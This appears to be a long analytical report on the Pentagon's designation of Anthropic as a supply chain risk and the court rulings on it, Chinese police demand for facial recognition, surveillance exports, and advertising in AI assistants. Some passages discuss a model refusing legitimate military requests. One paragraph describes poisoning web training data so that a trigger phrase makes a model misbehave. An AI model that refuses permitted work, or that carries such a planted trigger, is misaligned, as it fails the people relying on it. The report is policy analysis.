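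The wording of OpenAI's contract may partly explain why the Pentagon accepted its terms but not Anthropic's. The terms that OpenAI published in February let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. They ruled out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's limit therefore largely repeated rules the government already had, while Anthropic wanted its limit to apply even where the law allowed the use. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater".

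If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon cannot have been objecting to the limits themselves, and retaliation becomes a more likely explanation. If OpenAI's limits only restate existing law, the Pentagon gave up little by accepting them. The published wording on weapons suggests that the limits only restate the law, but the full contracts are not public.

As with Maven, the Pentagon also responded to a supplier's refusal by beginning to move existing work to other developers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude and had begun using frontier models tuned for the military.

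### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress wrote both statutes to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but it defined the risk differently in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
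| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two to one, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. He must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The section does not allow him to stop defence contractors from dealing with the supplier on unrelated work.

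Section 4713 also covers exclusion from contracts and subcontracts. It normally requires the government to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth claimed an urgent national security interest in acting immediately.

### The California ruling

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the contract terms in silence.

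It did not persuade her. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials praised its work, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. One business day after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying it, in which he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

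The official explanation also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither. It hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, cannot see what users ask and cannot change the model afterwards. An update means training a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using it. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates.

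Judge Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress was concerned with covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly stated which terms it would not accept. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

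Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin blocked the punishment but confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier at any time.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

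The majority's argument begins with Anthropic training Claude to decline certain tasks. Katsas held that this counts as manipulating how Claude works, because the statute concerns the effect on the product and does not require a bad motive. Anthropic could therefore train a future model to refuse a military use it disliked, and a defence system that relied on that model might then "fail to engage". By this stage the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that control over training and possible updates was enough for the court.

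There was little evidence that this would happen. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two incidents. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and according to the California order it had been using the commercial Claude, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

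The other incident concerned a military operation. The majority accepted that Anthropic had claimed the operation would breach Claude's terms of use. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software vendor about the use of Claude, Anthropic did nothing to stop it, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Claude Gov did not refuse an order in either incident.

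The majority asked only whether the secretary's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour, so it did not need stronger evidence. It also excused his failure to follow the required procedure, because following it would not have changed his decision. This makes the procedure a weak protection, since an official who has already made up his mind can skip the step meant to make him reconsider.

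The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for speaking, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under section 4713, and Lin also reviewed Trump's order and the ban on all commercial activity, which went far beyond what a contract dispute required. That explains only part of the difference, because Hegseth signed both formal designations on the same day, over the same dispute. The argument that the government retaliated is strongest for the broad bans and weaker for a rule about what the Pentagon's own systems may contain.

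### The Pentagon's best argument

An army has to know its equipment will work when an officer gives an order. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to allow exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. If so, an operation might have depended on a company executive answering the phone. Judges and voters can hold a defence secretary to account for unlawful surveillance or a wrongful attack, but they cannot do the same to an executive who refuses a lawful use.

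Ending the contract would not have solved the whole problem either, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, and officers could still rely on those products. Lin replied that Michael never raised this point in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules can exclude subcontractors.

Testing provides less reassurance than Lin's ruling suggests. If a model refuses one legitimate request in a thousand, the chance that 1,000 independent tests reveal no refusal is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The same model would refuse about ten of the next 10,000 such requests.

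But the same calculation applies to a model from OpenAI or xAI. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic differed in being open about the uses it opposed, and a supplier that states its limits in advance is easier to plan around than one that keeps them to itself. The Pentagon's argument therefore justifies choosing a supplier with fewer conditions much more than it justifies treating Anthropic as a security threat.

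Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Congress meant to protect government systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI if its relations with the Pentagon broke down.

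### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample on which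 to base a prediction.

In the meantime, Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can enforce the other designation. A contractor does not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq. Even then, the ban covers only work on that contract, so a company could stop using Claude in a product for the army and keep using it in its accounts department. Steptoe found in mid-October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

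Michael maintained his view on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, telling CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exclusions in the court record, and he did not explain the difference. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said the department did not use it for war or supply chain activities.

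### The value of the contract and the cost of exclusion

Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $50 million every six months. That was a useful sum when the company signed it, equal to around 4% of its revenue of about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, $50 million would have been 0.3% of revenue. By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning about $184 million a day, so the whole agreement was worth little more than one day's sales.

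The designations threatened much more revenue than the contract was worth. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could have earned from the contract in a year. Anthropic gave these estimates in a lawsuit, where it had reason to emphasise the damage, but the government offered no evidence against them.

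The gap arises because contractors have more to lose than Anthropic's contract was worth. A company might sell $500 million of equipment to the military each year and spend $5 million on Claude. If it thinks using Claude puts even 2% of its military sales at risk, the expected loss is $10 million, and switching to another model looks sensible. The Pentagon does not have to pay or even contact the company for this to happen.

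Before Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking for ways to end it. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court and told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

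The D.C. Circuit was less concerned when it refused in April to suspend the designation under section 4713. It saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. Anthropic's later results support this judgement so far, as its revenue grew enormously and its share offering set a record. However, the injunction had stopped the broadest measures after a month, so these results do not show what those measures would have done if they had stayed in force.

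The pressure failed in its immediate aim of making Anthropic drop its exclusions. The government also had reasons to keep working with the company. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed. In April, according to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities. A supplier has influence over the state when it offers something the state cannot easily get elsewhere. A small developer that relied on military contractors for most of its sales would find it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

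### When the supplier limits the customer

By contrast, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been using in September 2025. The Guardian and two Israeli news organisations had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and its investigation found evidence that supported parts of the report.

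Microsoft could do this because it ran the service in its own data centres. Owning the computers gives a supplier practical control that a contract clause does not. Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot see how the Pentagon uses it, so it relies on the Pentagon's promise to follow its usage policy. If the Pentagon had broken that promise, Anthropic might never have found out.

Even so, this control had limits. Microsoft did not read its customer's data and began its investigation only after journalists published their findings. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, before Microsoft acted. Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli defence ministry continued. Microsoft's customer was also foreign and had little power over the company's other sales, whereas the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's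 relations with thousands of American companies.

### Whether commercial models belong in military systems

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about two uses but agreed that Claude should be part of military work. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker question military use of such AI. They argue that debate about dangerous AI has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected what armed forces already do with AI, such as gathering intelligence, watching people and choosing targets.

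One objection concerns personal data. Developers train commercial models on vast amounts of text and images from the internet, including information about identifiable people. They cannot reliably remove this information or stop others from using it to find and track someone. Because these models are widely available, a country's adversaries can use them this way too.

The other objection concerns security. An attacker can plant material on a public website that, if a developer collects it for training, teaches the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Every military system that uses the model is then at risk. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker conclude that military AI and personal data may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models.

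If they are right, Anthropic's two exclusions leave much of the danger in place. An analyst could still use Claude Gov to sort through foreign intelligence and suggest targets for an officer to approve, and the officer might have little time to check them. Their argument is also a better reason for the Pentagon to worry about black-box models than the one it offered in court, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon chose to replace Claude.

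A common argument for accepting military work is that less careful developers will do it if careful ones refuse. Events after Google left Maven, and after the break with Anthropic, support the claim that someone else will take the contract, but they don't show that a careful supplier makes the military more careful. Being on classified networks didn't let Anthropic see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the company was replaced after it tried to keep two conditions.

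A supplier's objections have some value, because the dispute made public a change in contract terms that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But a developer's conditions last only as long as its contract. Legislation could bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. OpenAI says it supports such laws for the highest-risk military uses, though the European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts military systems.

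## Police demand and facial recognition in China

Chinese police forces have bought facial recognition software from hundreds of companies. Economists can therefore study whether a state customer changes what companies build, by comparing what these companies produced before and after their first police contract. The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic offer weaker evidence on this question because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change the terms for an existing model.

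Facial recognition software matches faces in photographs or video with each other or with a database of known people. Developers need enormous numbers of images to train it, and in China the police have collected many of the most useful ones.

### What a police contract gives a company

A police contract brings a company revenue and can also give it data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) describes a contract that a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed in August 2018, which required the company to supply a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company doing such work may see video from street cameras and photographs labelled with names. It can use them to train an algorithm that recognises the same person in several videos, then adapt the algorithm for a shop that wants to track customers around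 the store. Unlike Zuboff's behavioural surplus, which comes from a company's own users, this data comes from the state.

The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us." But a police contract could also reduce a company's commercial output, because engineers who are busy with a police system can't write software for shops. The economists break the overall effect of additional government data into four parts:

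Δq/Δg = ∂q/∂g + (∂q/∂p)(Δp/Δg) + (∂q/∂s)(Δs/Δg) + (∂q/∂n)(Δn/Δg)

Here q is the amount of commercial software a company produces and g is the government data it can use. The term ∂q/∂g is the direct benefit of better training data. Private data, p, may fall if the company stops collecting its own. Shared tools, s, may improve, for instance if the company learns to manage large datasets by handling police video. The staff and equipment left for commercial work, n, may shrink. Theory alone cannot determine whether the total effect is positive, zero or negative.

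### Comparing contracts with more and less data

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these companies, 1,095 had won at least one contract. To measure output, the economists counted the new products and major upgrades that companies must register with a ministry. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into commercial, government and general software.

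The contracts do not record how much data a company received, so the economists used the number of cameras as a proxy. They called a police contract data-rich if the prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had bought more high-resolution cameras per person than the median. They then compared how much companies' output changed after a data-rich first police contract and after a data-poor one.

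After adjusting for industry-wide trends, the economists found that a company had released about 5.8 more commercial products three years after a data-poor contract than shortly before it. After a data-rich contract, the increase was about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20.2% of what these companies had produced before their contracts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 additional government products, so companies did not increase their commercial output by producing less for the state.

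This design is more convincing than a simple comparison of companies with and without police contracts. Every company in it had won a police contract, so any benefit that all such contracts bring, such as prestige, cancels out. The two groups had also followed similar trends beforehand. The result held when the economists controlled for the contract's value, the prefecture's wealth and the work the contract required. It also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded contracts in a company's home province, where political connections might have helped it.

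The evidence is weakest on the role of the data itself. Nobody observed police video entering a training set, and a prefecture with many cameras may differ from others in ways the controls miss, such as demanding a more ambitious system that teaches the company more. Companies with data-rich contracts were already larger on average, with capital of $35.3 million against $19.9 million. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality or sales.

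Sorting errors are a smaller concern. The neural network identified a product's intended customer correctly in about 72% of test cases. If it mistook a tenth of the additional government products for commercial ones, that would explain about 0.3 of the 1.9 additional commercial products.

### Whether political unrest increases the demand

The police buy software to catch thieves and find missing children as well as to control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines how much political control matters to these purchases. It compares 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases in the same prefecture in the following quarter. The episodes come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports.

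When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the increase in unrest. The police also bought more cameras. Forces that had bought the software later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired had desk jobs.

Another factor could still cause both unrest and purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more disputes and more money for technology. The economists therefore used the weather to find unrest that arose partly by chance. Thunder or heavy rain can keep people off the streets, but it is unlikely to make a police department order facial recognition. They used an algorithm to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables, their combinations and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China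 that day. Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by about 0.38 standard deviations.

That figure depends somewhat on how the data are randomly divided. When the economists repeated the method with 100 different random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, so the effect is still positive, but 0.38 is on the high side. Extreme weather could also affect police purchases by damaging the local economy, although controlling for local income and government revenue hardly changed the estimate.

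The same method suggests that facial recognition reduces unrest. Weather that favours protest produced less unrest where the police had already bought more of the software. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Facial recognition bought by schools, banks and other bodies outside the police had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run cities buying more technology and having fewer protests. However, the police chose where to buy the software, so other forms of repression may have grown alongside it and contributed to the result. The estimate is also imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

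### What companies built after contracts linked to unrest

Beraja and colleagues call a police contract politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They acknowledge that they never observe the motive. Some of these police departments had probably planned to buy the software anyway.

Companies produced about 10.7 more software products within two years of winning such a contract, and about five of them were commercial. To separate the effect of police work from that of any government contract in a tense city, the economists also compared these companies with others that had won contracts there from bodies outside the police. The results for commercial software vary considerably:

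| Comparison | Additional commercial products after two years | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after a police contract | 5.1 | 0.4 to 9.8 |
| Police contract against another government contract | 5.5 | 1.2 to 9.7 |
| The same, allowing for company size and contract value | 2.0 | −1.2 to 5.1 |
| The same, with unrest predicted from the weather | 1.6 | 0.3 to 2.8 |

The drop from 5.5 to 2.0 may mean that police contracts help partly because they are large, in which case revenue explains some of the effect and data explains less. The economists reply that money is one of the ways a politically motivated contract encourages innovation, so controlling for contract value removes part of the contract's real effect. That is fair if the question is whether police demand matters, but it makes the finding weaker evidence about the role of data.

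Police contracts that followed unrest led to at least as much commercial software as police contracts in calmer places. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer. State demand therefore seems to have increased the total amount of facial recognition software rather than just moving business between companies.

This supports the claim that material conditions influence which systems companies build, but only within one industry. The sample contains only facial recognition companies, so it cannot show, for example, whether police money drew engineers away from medical AI. Beraja and colleagues argue that repression contributes to China's success in AI and that AI contributes to the country's political stability, but they do not claim that either is the main cause.

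### Exports of surveillance technology

A large home market can help companies sell abroad, because they develop and improve their products for domestic customers first. Economists call this the home-market effect. Chinese facial recognition companies that won a police contract after unrest were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies with other government contracts in similar places. This is a large increase from a small base, since only about 1% of companies with such police contracts exported between 2014 and 2021.

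In a wider study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. They started with the bibliography of a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, and added deals that companies had announced. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China. They averaged 2.2 deals each with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while strong democracies averaged 1.6 and 2.4. Overall, though, strong democracies bought more than twice as much, at 18.2 deals each against 8.5. The claim that less democratic states have a particularly high demand for the technology depends on comparing these purchases with their imports of other advanced products, such as robots. That comparison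 is reasonable because rich democracies import more of almost everything.

Less democratic countries were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Their imports had not been growing unusually beforehand, and the pattern did not appear in strong democracies or in imports of other Chinese technology. Governments therefore probably wanted the surveillance AI because of the unrest. The same countries' political institutions tended to deteriorate at the time, but the data do not show that the imports contributed. A government seeking more control may buy surveillance AI and restrict elections as parts of one plan, and might have restricted elections just as much without the technology.

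Counting deals also gives a contract for a whole city the same weight as one for a single building, and it may miss some American sales to autocracies, which companies may be reluctant to announce. Beraja and colleagues got very similar results when they left the United States out of the comparison. Their data include ordinary security work, such as equipment from the German company Bosch for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, so a deal is not in itself evidence of repression.

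### Research papers and surveillance patents

In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues studied a much earlier stage of the process. Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers.

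They read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents closely and recorded what kind of data each technology was meant to extract. This included data about people in 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. They also searched the patents in the full collection for words associated with surveillance, such as "facial recognition" and "criminal". Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 53% in the 1990s to 78% in the 2010s. The number of such papers grew fivefold, but the share is the better measure because the conference also grew.

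These figures show that surveillance technology makes wide use of academic research, but not that demand for surveillance caused the research. A patent comes after the paper it cites, and its inventor may have had no contact with the researchers. For example, patents for medical scanners, factory robots and police cameras might all cite a paper on a better way to find the edges of objects in an image. That paper would count as having a surveillance patent even if the researcher had only thought about scanners. Keywords can also pick up patents that mention surveillance as one possible use among many.

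Researchers might still choose topics with such customers in mind. Testing this would require a change in demand that affected only some laboratories, such as the sudden loss of a police or military grant. The Chinese contract studies make a comparison of this kind, but only for one industry in one country. Kalluri and colleagues cover a whole research field over three decades, but they have no comparison group of laboratories unaffected by surveillance demand.

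### How police use AI now

The Chinese contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before the spread of chatbots and other general-purpose models. Since June 2025, new Chinese rules have restricted how organisations use facial recognition, for example by requiring them in many situations to offer another way to confirm someone's identity. But the rules exempt the use of facial data for research and for training algorithms, so the central step of the mechanism is largely unaffected.

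Chinese police have also shown interest in language models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert campaigns against the government's critics abroad. These cases show what some officials wanted to do, but not how common such work is, because OpenAI can see only how people use its own product.

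Local police forces in China announced in 2025 that they were installing open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A police force can run such a model on its own computers without giving the developer the money or data that a facial recognition contract brought.

British police are also expanding facial recognition, but under different rules. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, after its cameras scanned more than three million faces. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would increase the number of vans with this equipment from 10 to 50. The London system almost immediately deletes the facial data of people who do not match its watchlist, so a supplier can earn money from it but has much less opportunity to train on the faces of passers-by. If Chinese companies produced more commercial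 software mainly because of data, British contracts should do less to increase suppliers' commercial output.

### Whether the results apply to general-purpose models

The strongest reason to doubt that these findings apply more widely is that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mainly on public text, computer code and material they buy or generate. Street surveillance video would add little to a model that writes software. In Beraja and colleagues' economic model, government data may have no effect on commercial output when private data is a close enough substitute, and it probably is for much of what a chatbot does.

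Even within China, facial recognition may have been a special case. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) notes that institutional and technical obstacles kept the government from sharing data as efficiently with companies in other sectors. The economists themselves expect similar effects mainly where governments hold most of the data, as with satellite images and medical records. For example, if a health service hired an AI company to analyse patients' scans, the work could help the company build a product for private hospitals.

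Revenue from state contracts also matters less to the largest developers. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement brought it little money and no training data. The Pentagon's needs did influence Claude Gov, but Anthropic adapted it from a model it had already built for other customers. Many Chinese companies, by contrast, had developed their software around the needs and data of the police.

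## Advertising in AI assistants

Chinese facial recognition companies got much of their data from the police, while companies that run AI assistants get it from their users, who often tell the assistant about their plans, budgets and worries in full sentences. When a company uses those conversations to choose advertisements, they become part of what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

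OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT. Sam Altman had earlier called advertising a last resort, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026). The test began in the United States on 9 February for logged-in adults using the free version or Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. More expensive subscriptions have no ads.

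OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI labels the ads and places them outside the answer. During the test, it did not show ads to users it believed were under 18 or place them near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks but cannot read conversations. Users can turn off personalisation, and free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

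By the end of August, OpenAI's advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in most campaigns advertisers were paying for clicks or aiming for results such as purchases. Many advertisers also used software that tells OpenAI what people do on their websites after seeing an ad. OpenAI thus receives information about its users from advertisers, although it does not share users' conversations with them.

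On 21 October OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had by then run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualized advertising revenue rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day at the end of November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether the increase will last. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that some advertising agencies had complained in August that ChatGPT ads were not producing results.

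### Meta's use of conversations

Meta uses conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose ads and other content on Facebook and Instagram. It announced this on 1 October 2025 and started on 16 December. More than a billion people use Meta AI every month, according to PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December* (2025). In an example from The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* (2025), someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking may see more hiking ads and posts outside the conversation. Meta also uses voice recordings, photos and videos from its smart glasses, according to Shibu's *Meta Is Using Your AI Chatbot Conversations for the Ad Algorithm*.

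Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. *Meta to use AI chat data from 1 billion+ users* (afaqs!, 2025) reports that Meta also ignores conversations from before 16 December and does not combine accounts that the user has not linked. The launch excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Other conversations can still reveal information about the topics Meta says it avoids. For example, repeated requests for low-sugar recipes may suggest that a user has diabetes, even if the user never mentions it.

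In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend Meta's AI chatbot advertising plan. Meta went ahead, and people in the United States can avoid it only by not using Meta AI, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also personalise Meta AI's answers with data about what people do on other companies' websites and apps. Until then it had used this data mainly to choose ads. Users can turn off the personalisation but not the data collection (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Data collected for advertising can now influence what the assistant tells people, even if no advertiser pays for a particular answer.

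### When targeting becomes necessary

The company pays for the computing power used to answer free users, who bring in no subscription revenue. Advertising can cover this cost if people see enough ads or if each ad earns enough. The longer people use the assistant, the more ads the company can show them. Knowing more about a person helps the company choose ads that the person will click on, so advertisers pay more.

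The following example shows how the two are connected. It uses recent figures for ChatGPT where they exist and assumptions where they don't:

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users who do not pay | 1.1 billion | Sourced: 1.2 billion users minus 100 million who pay |
| Advertising revenue per free user | $2.73 a year | Calculated from sources: $3 billion ÷ 1.1 billion |
| The same without personal data | $1.36 a year | Assumed to be half as much |
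| Computing cost per free user | $2 a year | Assumed |
| Messages per free user | 500 a year | Assumed |

At the assumed cost of $2 a year per free user, the company makes 73 cents on each one if it uses personal data to target ads and loses 64 cents if it doesn't. It needs targeting to cover its costs if they are between $1.36 and $2.73 per user. If they are lower, ads based only on the current conversation would be enough, and if they are higher, even targeted ads would not cover them. At the $2 billion rate from before the holidays, targeted ads would bring in only $1.82 per user, which is less than the assumed cost.

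The cost of serving a free user is not public. Answering users may have cost OpenAI about $8 billion in 2025, and Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users for February 2026. Together these figures imply roughly $9 a year per user, but that average includes subscribers and businesses, who probably use far more computing power than free users.

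In the example, a message costs 0.4 cents and brings in 0.55 cents with targeting or 0.27 cents without it. If a user sends another 100 messages, the company gains about 15 cents with targeting and loses about 13 cents without it. The company therefore profits from longer use, and has a reason to encourage it, only when ads bring in more than the messages cost. OpenAI offers fewer messages to free users who refuse ads, which fits this reasoning. Longer conversations also reveal more about users, which can make later ads more valuable.

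Europe provides some evidence of what personal data is worth. Since January 2026, Meta has had to give users there the option of less personalised ads, which it chooses based on what they view in that session and basic facts such as age and location. Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising revenue grew by 18% in Europe in the third quarter and by 33% in the United States and Canada. If European revenue had also grown by 33%, it would have been $16.1 billion instead of $14.2 billion, so actual revenue was about 11% lower. Meta doesn't disclose how many people chose the new option. If a quarter of users did and nothing else differed, each of them would have brought in about 45% less, close to the half assumed above. But European revenue had grown by around 40% in the first quarter, when the option already existed, so other causes probably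 matter too.

Personal data may also be worth less to a chatbot than to a social network. A person who asks a chatbot which tent to buy has already revealed what an advertiser most needs to know. If using past chats to target ads raised revenue by only a tenth, ads that didn't use them would bring in about $2.48 per user, enough to cover the assumed cost.

An expert cited in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) predicts that companies will next design chatbots to keep people talking. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Its payment terms also weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, because an advertiser who pays per click pays OpenAI nothing for an hour of conversation without clicks. But the same terms strengthen the incentive to learn what a person is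 about to buy.

### Paying customers and flattery

Anthropic, which mocked ChatGPT's ads in Super Bowl commercials, depends much less on free users than OpenAI does. More than 1,900 customers each brought it at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI would need about 370,000 free users to earn $1 million a year from advertising at the rate in the example.

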